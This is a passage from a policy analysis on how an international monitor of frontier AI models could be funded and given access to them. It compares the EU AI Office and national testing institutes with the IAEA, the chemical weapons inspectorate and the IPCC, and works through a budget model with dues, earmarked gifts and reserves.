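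### Alliances, access and budgets

Rivalry between states explains the competing standards better than competition for donors does. The United States has publicly described its work in the Network as a way to counter authoritarian influence, and ITU gives China a place to promote its standards, which the Network does not. New forums are appearing along similar lines. In July 2026, 29 countries signed up to a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai. According to The Next Web, Xi Jinping presented Beijing at the conference as the natural leader of global AI governance. Governments can pay for such forums directly, regardless of UN agencies' budgets.

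Rivalry does not explain everything, since some of the same governments take part in both the International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel, and ITU began its work before the Network existed. Governments and companies pay ITU to write standards, which gives it a general reason to add AI testing to its mandate, but its published entries contain no evidence of that motive.

The gap in investigations is best explained by companies' control over access to their models, together with laws that do little to limit that control. Before August, the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic remained under pressure to do so. Anthropic had also declined to meet members of the European Parliament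 about Mythos, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. More donations to the Network would not have changed these decisions.

When the EU's powers took effect, the Office moved within weeks from accepting voluntary documents to making formal requests, with no change in its mandate and no new donor. This explanation predicts that shift, but the evidence is early because the companies' replies are not public and the Office has not yet shown that it can compel access to a model.

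A shortage of money matters more than competition for it. The EU AI Office's unit for evaluating advanced models has 36 people. In May 2026, five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission that the Office's resources did not match its task. A larger share of the EU's budget could solve that problem without harming any rival testing institute.

The institutes do compete for credit. NIST states that CAISI founded the Network, and the British AI minister promised to "lead from the front, shape the global future of AI". Ministers have to justify the expense at home, as aid ministers do. This has led to competing press releases, but the Network has also produced a shared manual. In Zambia, by contrast, HIV donors' wish for their own results contributed to separate records and supply systems. Secure national funding may explain the difference, but the institutes' governments are also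 mostly allies, and writing a manual costs far less than delivering drugs.

Even when a testing institute has secure funding from one government, a minister could close it by withdrawing the money. FEWS NET stopped warning of famines when the United States froze its funding. If an institute closed, the other members of the Network would have no duty to take over its tests and no right of access to the models that companies had let it examine.

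## What carries over to an international monitor of advanced AI

An international monitor that tested frontier models for many governments could keep working even if one government closed its own institute. Nobody has set one up, so most of the evidence on how to fund one comes from health and humanitarian relief. Because AI differs from those fields, some of their lessons apply less strongly to it and others more strongly.

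### Where AI differs from aid

A team checking vaccination figures can pay for the interviewers, vehicles and sample of villages it needs, but a team checking a frontier model needs the developer's consent or a law that overrides it. Chatham House sees little prospect of an international agreement that would provide such a law. It argues that the United States has no reason to bind its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Because a monitor with secure finances might still have nothing to test, the lessons about funding are weaker for AI, while the problem of access strengthens the lesson from Bosnia's prisons, where commanders used lenient visitors as an excuse to keep out the strict one.

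Testers who have gained access still need money. Britain committed £100 million over two years to its testing institute in 2023, which Chatham House estimates is less than the major AI developers spend in a week. A monitor that could not afford the computing power for its own tests would have to accept the developers' results even where it had a right to check them.

Rivalry between the strongest states makes sharing harder. The main HIV donors were allies, and they still built separate supply chains in the same countries. The committee that rations emergency cholera vaccine had an easier task, because all four of its members wanted outbreaks to end. The United States and China each hope to gain an advantage from the technology the monitor would examine, so joint committees and pooled funds look less promising for AI than for cholera. The history of earmarking is more relevant to AI, because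 rivals have more reason to restrict how their contributions are used.

Donors to an AI monitor may also have money at stake in its findings. Few donors to malaria or famine relief could profit from a mild report, and in the malaria dispute the complaint about the Gates Foundation concerned linked grants, not profits. But a foundation that holds shares in an AI company could profit from a mild report on AI. Governments courting the industry have a similar conflict. According to Chatham House, Britain's government promised to regulate AI and then concentrated on attracting American investment. These conflicts strengthen the case against letting donors choose what the monitor studies.

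Test results also go out of date quickly. Lim and colleagues exposed the inflated vaccination figures eight years after Gavi's rewards began, and their work was still useful because the vaccine and the clinics had hardly changed. A developer may replace a frontier model within months of a test. A late check can still discredit a bad method, but it comes too late to help a government decide whether to allow the model. Independent counts are therefore less able to repair the damage afterwards, which strengthens the case for permanent staff. A donor who specifies the tests in a two-year grant is choosing them for models that do not exist yet.

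### Nuclear inspectors and their dues

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the obvious model for an AI monitor. It checks that countries are not secretly using nuclear material for weapons. About 800 inspectors carry out almost 3,000 field checks each year, according to *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* (Carlson and Tilemann, 2026), a newspaper column by two fellows of a network of Asian and Pacific security experts.

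The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, nearly all of it from members' dues. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) puts the cost of verification at €223.7 million, of which €172.4 million comes from the regular budget. The agency has to ask donors for the other €51.3 million, mainly for inspections and equipment. For nuclear security, the work of helping countries guard nuclear material against theft and sabotage, the regular budget covers only €7.3 million, and the agency hopes to raise €43.0 million from donors. Members have therefore paid jointly for most of the checks they require of each other, but have left nuclear security, which is arguably as important, mostly to donations.

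Members have also been holding the dues down. The secretariat asked for a budget that would keep pace with inflation, but members froze it in cash terms, which left it €51.0 million smaller over the two years. Carlson and Tilemann trace this practice to the 1980s, when the large Western payers began pressing for zero budget growth across the UN system. The IAEA then turned to voluntary contributions, often from the same governments that had refused to raise their dues. WHO's finances changed similarly, although IAEA verification never became as dependent on voluntary contributions as WHO did.

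The more urgent weakness is late payment. IAEA rules require members to pay their dues in full within thirty days of the request or by the start of the financial year, whichever is later. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* reports that €124.2 million was still unpaid, equal to nearly a third of the 2025 dues, and calls the increase unprecedented. By June 2026 the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of members had not yet paid, according to the European Union's *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026).

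The United States and China together owe 45 per cent of the dues, and both increasingly pay late. Carlson and Tilemann call this "bullying behaviour" that may influence the agency's priorities. They give no example of a programme that changed as a result, but the influence is plausible, because a government that controls when nearly a quarter of the budget arrives has some of the power of a donor, even though its money carries no conditions. The only penalty is the loss of voting rights after more than two years of arrears, which has been enough to prevent prolonged default but does not deter a government from paying ten months late.

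The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has the same problem. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported in November that the organisation lacked a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its 2026 dues in full. Its head told staff that operations would pause in December. The organisation may also have to suspend the destruction of banned munitions in Syria.

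Inspectors need access as well as money. The IAEA (2026) reported that by June 2026 it had gone almost a year without access to the Iranian sites attacked in June 2025, and could not verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Iran is bound by an inspection agreement, so even a legal right of entry does not guarantee access during a war.

The nuclear comparison is weakest on who pays and who gets inspected. IAEA inspectors mostly check countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, have made no such promise, so the two largest contributors mostly fund inspections of other countries. An AI monitor would spend most of its time on companies in those two countries. If they also paid 45 per cent of its dues, they could slow an unwelcome inspection by paying late.

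### The climate panel and its gifts

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research, and governments had it in mind when they designed the UN's AI Panel. Its two UN host agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, do not give it a secure budget, and it relies on voluntary funding from member countries and organisations (IPCC, 2026). Contributors to its trust fund have included the European Union and both host agencies (IPCC, 2025).

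Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* puts the IPCC's operating budget at about $9 million a year, roughly a fiftieth of the IAEA's regular budget. The IPCC can manage on this because scientists volunteer hundreds of hours each to write its reports. Donors also pay into a single fund, so a government cannot easily pay for a particular chapter it wants.

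The IPCC's shared trust fund has not secured steady contributions, however. It has shrunk by roughly 30 per cent in recent years, partly because the United States stopped contributing. In mid-2026 an IPCC official told delegates at the Bonn climate talks that only 19 per cent of that year's approved budget had arrived, according to PINA, a Pacific news service. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that the head of the UN Environment Programme had warned that spending exceeded contributions. Jim Skea, who chairs the IPCC and knows its accounts but has reason to reassure donors and scientists, still expected to have enough money to finish the current reports by 2029, except in the worst cases.

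Disagreement between governments has done the IPCC at least as much harm as the shortage of money. Their October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row at which they failed to settle both the budget and the timetable for the next reports. They agreed on a 2027 budget online that December but postponed the talks on the timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). AFP's *Climate panel settles budget row but report deadlock persists* (2026) notes that the dispute had threatened to hamper the scientists' work. A year's delay would matter more for a report on AI models than it does for one on the climate.

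The IPCC's volunteer-based funding model suits a body that only assesses research, but it would work poorly for one that tests AI systems. Volunteers cannot donate the computing power or secure buildings that tests require, and staff who handle dangerous results need permanent contracts. Salaries and benefits take up 74 per cent of the IAEA's operating budget.

### A monitor with a budget of 100

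Suppose the monitor has an annual budget of 100 units. Testing frontier models costs 60, and the other 40 pays for training officials, holding conferences and writing reports.

In a first hypothetical case, the monitor receives 20 in dues and 80 in earmarked gifts. Donors assign only 30 of the 80 to testing because they prefer projects they can show to voters. Even if the monitor spends all its dues on testing, it has only 50 of the 60 it needs, although its total budget is 100.

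Suppose dues supply 60 and gifts 40. The monitor spends all the dues on testing and meets the need, whatever donors do with their money. Then a member that pays 22 per cent of the dues, the American share at WHO, leaves. The monitor loses 0.22 × 60 = 13.2 in dues and has 46.8 left. The table shows both versions, assuming the departing member's gifts continue.

| Monitor | Dues | Gifts for testing | Total for testing | Shortfall |
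|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly gifts | 20 | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| Mostly gifts, after the 22% payer leaves | 15.6 | 30 | 45.6 | 14.4 |
| Mostly dues | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Mostly dues, after the 22% payer leaves | 46.8 | 0 | 46.8 | 13.2 |

The monitor that relies on dues loses three times as much when the member leaves but still has slightly more for testing. If the departing government had also given 22 per cent of the earmarked testing money, the monitor that relies on gifts would lose another 6.6 and have only 39 left.

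If a member that pays a share *s* of the dues leaves, the remaining members can close the gap by each multiplying their payment by 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). For a share of 22 per cent this is 1 ÷ 0.78, a rise of about 28 per cent, so a country that used to pay 3 would pay 3.85. WHO's members approved a rise of 20 per cent after the American withdrawal. The same rise here would bring dues back to 56.2, still 3.8 short. Members could write the formula into the monitor's founding agreement, so that the rise would take effect without a new negotiation during a crisis.

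Until the higher dues arrive, the monitor needs a reserve equal to the lost share times the dues times the number of years the replacement takes, or *s* × 60 × *t*. The reserve is 13.2 if the replacement takes one year and 26.4 if members have to wait for the next two-year budget. An automatic formula that replaced the money in one year would therefore halve the reserve.

Late payment leads to a similar figure. If two members together owe 45 per cent of the dues, as at the IAEA, and both pay six months late, the monitor is temporarily short by 0.45 × 60 × 0.5 = 13.5. A reserve of between 13 and 14 would therefore cover either emergency, but not both at once.

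Existing reserves are much smaller than this. The IAEA's secretariat has proposed raising its reserve to one-twelfth of the regular budget, and the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* supports the idea. That would be about €37 million, less than a third of the €124.2 million in unpaid dues. For the imaginary monitor, a twelfth of the dues would be 5, enough to replace the missing 22 per cent for about four and a half months. A twelfth of the budget is sensible if many small members pay a few weeks late, but if the danger comes from one or two very large payers, the reserve should be based on what the largest payer owes.

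No such rule could protect the monitor if it lost both of its largest payers. With 45 per cent of the dues gone, the others would have to pay 82 per cent more, and they would probably refuse. Members could prevent this by capping each country's share, for example at 10 per cent. If one capped member left, the others would need to pay only about 11 per cent more. But the cap would raise their dues from the start. If the two largest shares fell from 45 to 20 per cent in total, everyone else would pay 80 per cent of the dues instead of 55, a permanent rise of about 45 per cent. Smaller governments would be paying this much to make the monitor independent of the two countries whose companies it inspects.

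Donors could usefully pay for the reserve at the start, because it needs a large sum only once. But relying on them to refill it would be a mistake, since WHO spent nearly three times as much from its contingency fund in 2025 as donors put in. If the monitor used up its reserve of 13.2, a 5.5 per cent surcharge on dues would restore it in four years.

Accounting rules matter too. Until June 2026, the UN had to return unspent money to governments even when they had never paid it in, according to UN News' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026). Under that rule, a monitor with an approved budget of 60 that received and spent 46.8 could end the year owing its members the 13.2 it never received. The General Assembly has overhauled the rule, but unpaid dues remain a problem. In August the American government planned to pay $850 million of the roughly $5 billion it owed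 the UN, according to ABC News' *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026).

### The proposals on the table

Tucker and colleagues want the UN's AI Panel to have ring-fenced or pooled money and a firewall between its scientists and the UN office that supports them. Ring-fencing or pooling the money would make it harder for a donor to steer the Panel, but would do little if the donor stopped giving. The IPCC already keeps its money in one fund and still lost about 30 per cent of it. The proposal also looks optimistic about funding, since a Panel with the IPCC's budget would need about $9 million a year, more than the $7.2 million that the UN's Digital Cooperation Fund had collected in total by the end of 2024.

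The relief clusters provide stronger evidence for the firewall, since separating applicants from judges was a simple remedy there. The firewall would require little more than a rule that staff who write policy or raise funds for the UN office stay out of the Panel's drafting.

Researchers at Oxford University proposed a more political design while governments were still negotiating. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) would have put a council of 40 elected governments above a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government. Four working groups would have covered AI's capabilities and risks, its effects on society, access to it, and its use in development. Governments on the council could have attached dissenting footnotes to the annual report, but they would have needed a two-thirds majority to approve it or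 change its wording.

With 40 members, that means 27 votes. A single government could not hold up a report, as it can in a consensus body like the IPCC, but 14 acting together could. This seems an improvement for a subject that changes so quickly. The ban on industry ties would also have kept out the current Panel members who work for American technology firms. The drawback is that governments would have voted on scientific findings, which the Panel's actual rules do not let them do.

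Morse and colleagues also suggested that existing bodies supply vice-chairs for the working groups. The British testing institute would help with risks, ITU with development, UNESCO with effects on society and UNDP with access. This might have eased the quarrel among UN offices by giving each a defined part in a common report, and it would have connected the Panel with the International AI Safety Report. It would also have placed agencies seeking money for AI projects inside the groups that judge whether such projects are needed, much as cluster leads judged their own bids. The design barely covers funding, and the council would advise on the budget only "if relevant". Its safeguards therefore deal with governments that want to edit a report, but not with what happens if they stop paying for it.

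Private money could pay for a body before governments agree on one. Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, argue that foundations should start one, because lawmakers move too slowly and companies can threaten to leave places that regulate them. The institution would bring governments together while they write their rules. It would also collect expertise, try out methods and publish what it learned. Harris and Deb estimate that American foundations granted more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. Deb works for Omidyar Network, the kind of philanthropic organisation they want to start the institution, and the network's affiliated fund later became one of the UN Panel's donors.

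The Gates-funded institute that exposed Gavi's errors is a precedent for a useful second opinion. However, that institute was able to use existing surveys, and a foundation cannot give AI testers a legal right to enter a company. Foundations that own technology shares would also have to disclose them. The plan is weaker now than in 2024 because the Panel, the Global Dialogue and the network of testing institutes have since taken on much of the convening. The history of global health organisations suggests that an "interim" body might also be hard to close.

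The UN Panel has proposed a Global AI Fund. McNeil (2026) explains in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that countries would pool money, computing power and expertise in the fund, which the UN would help to run. It would aim to widen access to AI, so it would not pay for oversight. It could still reduce duplicated training for officials in poorer countries if one committee compared the UN agencies' projects.

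McNeil objects that large technology firms would probably supply much of the fund, in cash or in kind, and that countries would become more dependent on them. The objection is especially strong for gifts in kind, because a committee can spend a company's cash on anything, but can use the company's cloud credits only on that company's cloud. Such gifts are therefore earmarked even inside a pooled fund. The Panel's proposal also looks self-serving because it favours a larger role for the UN, although the experts would not run the fund.

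In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. The signatories' inside knowledge of these systems gives their worry some weight. Like the shared register, the tools would be a common good, because a company that developed them alone would bear the cost while its rivals benefited. That is a good reason for governments to pay for them.

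Pacing tools would be easier to build than to use. The testing network produced a joint manual with no common budget, and allied governments could probably build the tools the same way, each paying its own experts. But each company would want proof that its competitors had slowed down too, and each government would want the same proof about its rivals. That requires inspectors with a right of entry in both the United States and China. An effort funded only by the United States would also be as easy to stop as the famine warnings were.

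### One monitor or several

Kerry and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution, pointed out that with several forums, others can carry on if one stalls. The troubles at the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate support this point, because no other body could take over most of their work when the money runs out.

*Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026), from the Bennett School at Cambridge University, describes an analysis of 1,041 policy documents that major international bodies, including the OECD, NATO, the African Union and the G20, issued over a decade. The researchers expected the forums to split along geopolitical lines, but found that they increasingly shared priorities, such as accountability for automated decisions, data protection and help for workers, while choosing different methods. On transparency, for example, the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN wants citizens to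 know when AI affects a decision about them, whereas the Asia-Pacific forum APEC stresses that officials should keep the final say. Turbov argues that such rules can give people equivalent protection without being identical, and that no single authority is necessary.

The finding makes fragmentation look less dangerous, but it supports a narrower conclusion. Turbov believes that the forums reached their priorities separately because they faced the same problems, yet also notes that the G20 endorsed the OECD's principles, so some of the agreement is copying. Shared words can also hide real disagreement. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) point out in *Global AI governance* that every G20 member supports fairness in AI, although the EU has moved to ban facial recognition technologies in the name of fairness while China permits systems that recognise ethnicity. The shared priorities that Turbov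 lists do not include tests of the most capable models, so all nine forums could agree on data protection and still leave the expensive work of testing to someone else.

Roberts and colleagues also prefer several bodies, for more practical reasons. They think rivalry and clumsy institutions make an ambitious new agency unrealistic, so governments should strengthen existing bodies and the links between them. They accept that separate work does little harm where the subjects are unrelated, such as autonomous weapons and business standards, but they criticise it where bodies write competing principles. Their own evidence shows that existing bodies can be weak, since fewer than a quarter of the countries that adopted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics had worked with UNESCO to put the policies into practice.

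The case for a single body is strongest for testing inside companies. If several monitors had to ask for entry, a company could choose the least demanding one, and if each ran its own secure laboratory, the fixed costs would leave less money for tests. One agency with 60 units could run the full set of tests in the example. Two agencies with 30 each could do so only if they divided the work, and then neither would check the other's. A single inspectorate is also more manageable here than in an industry with thousands of firms, because there are few developers to cover.

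Assessing research is different from testing, because a second review costs little and does not need a company's permission. Several panels could usefully read the same test results if their members and methods differed, and a single inspectorate would give them better evidence than company reports. Governments could keep a backup for testing without a second full agency. National institutes could repeat a sample of the monitor's tests under the same rules of access, and one could agree in advance to take over if the monitor's money ran out. The shared hunger scale already allows something similar, since a partner organisation can publish its own classification when the group cannot agree. An AI agreement would have to give the backup institute the monitor's right of entry as well as its methods, or companies could refuse to admit it.
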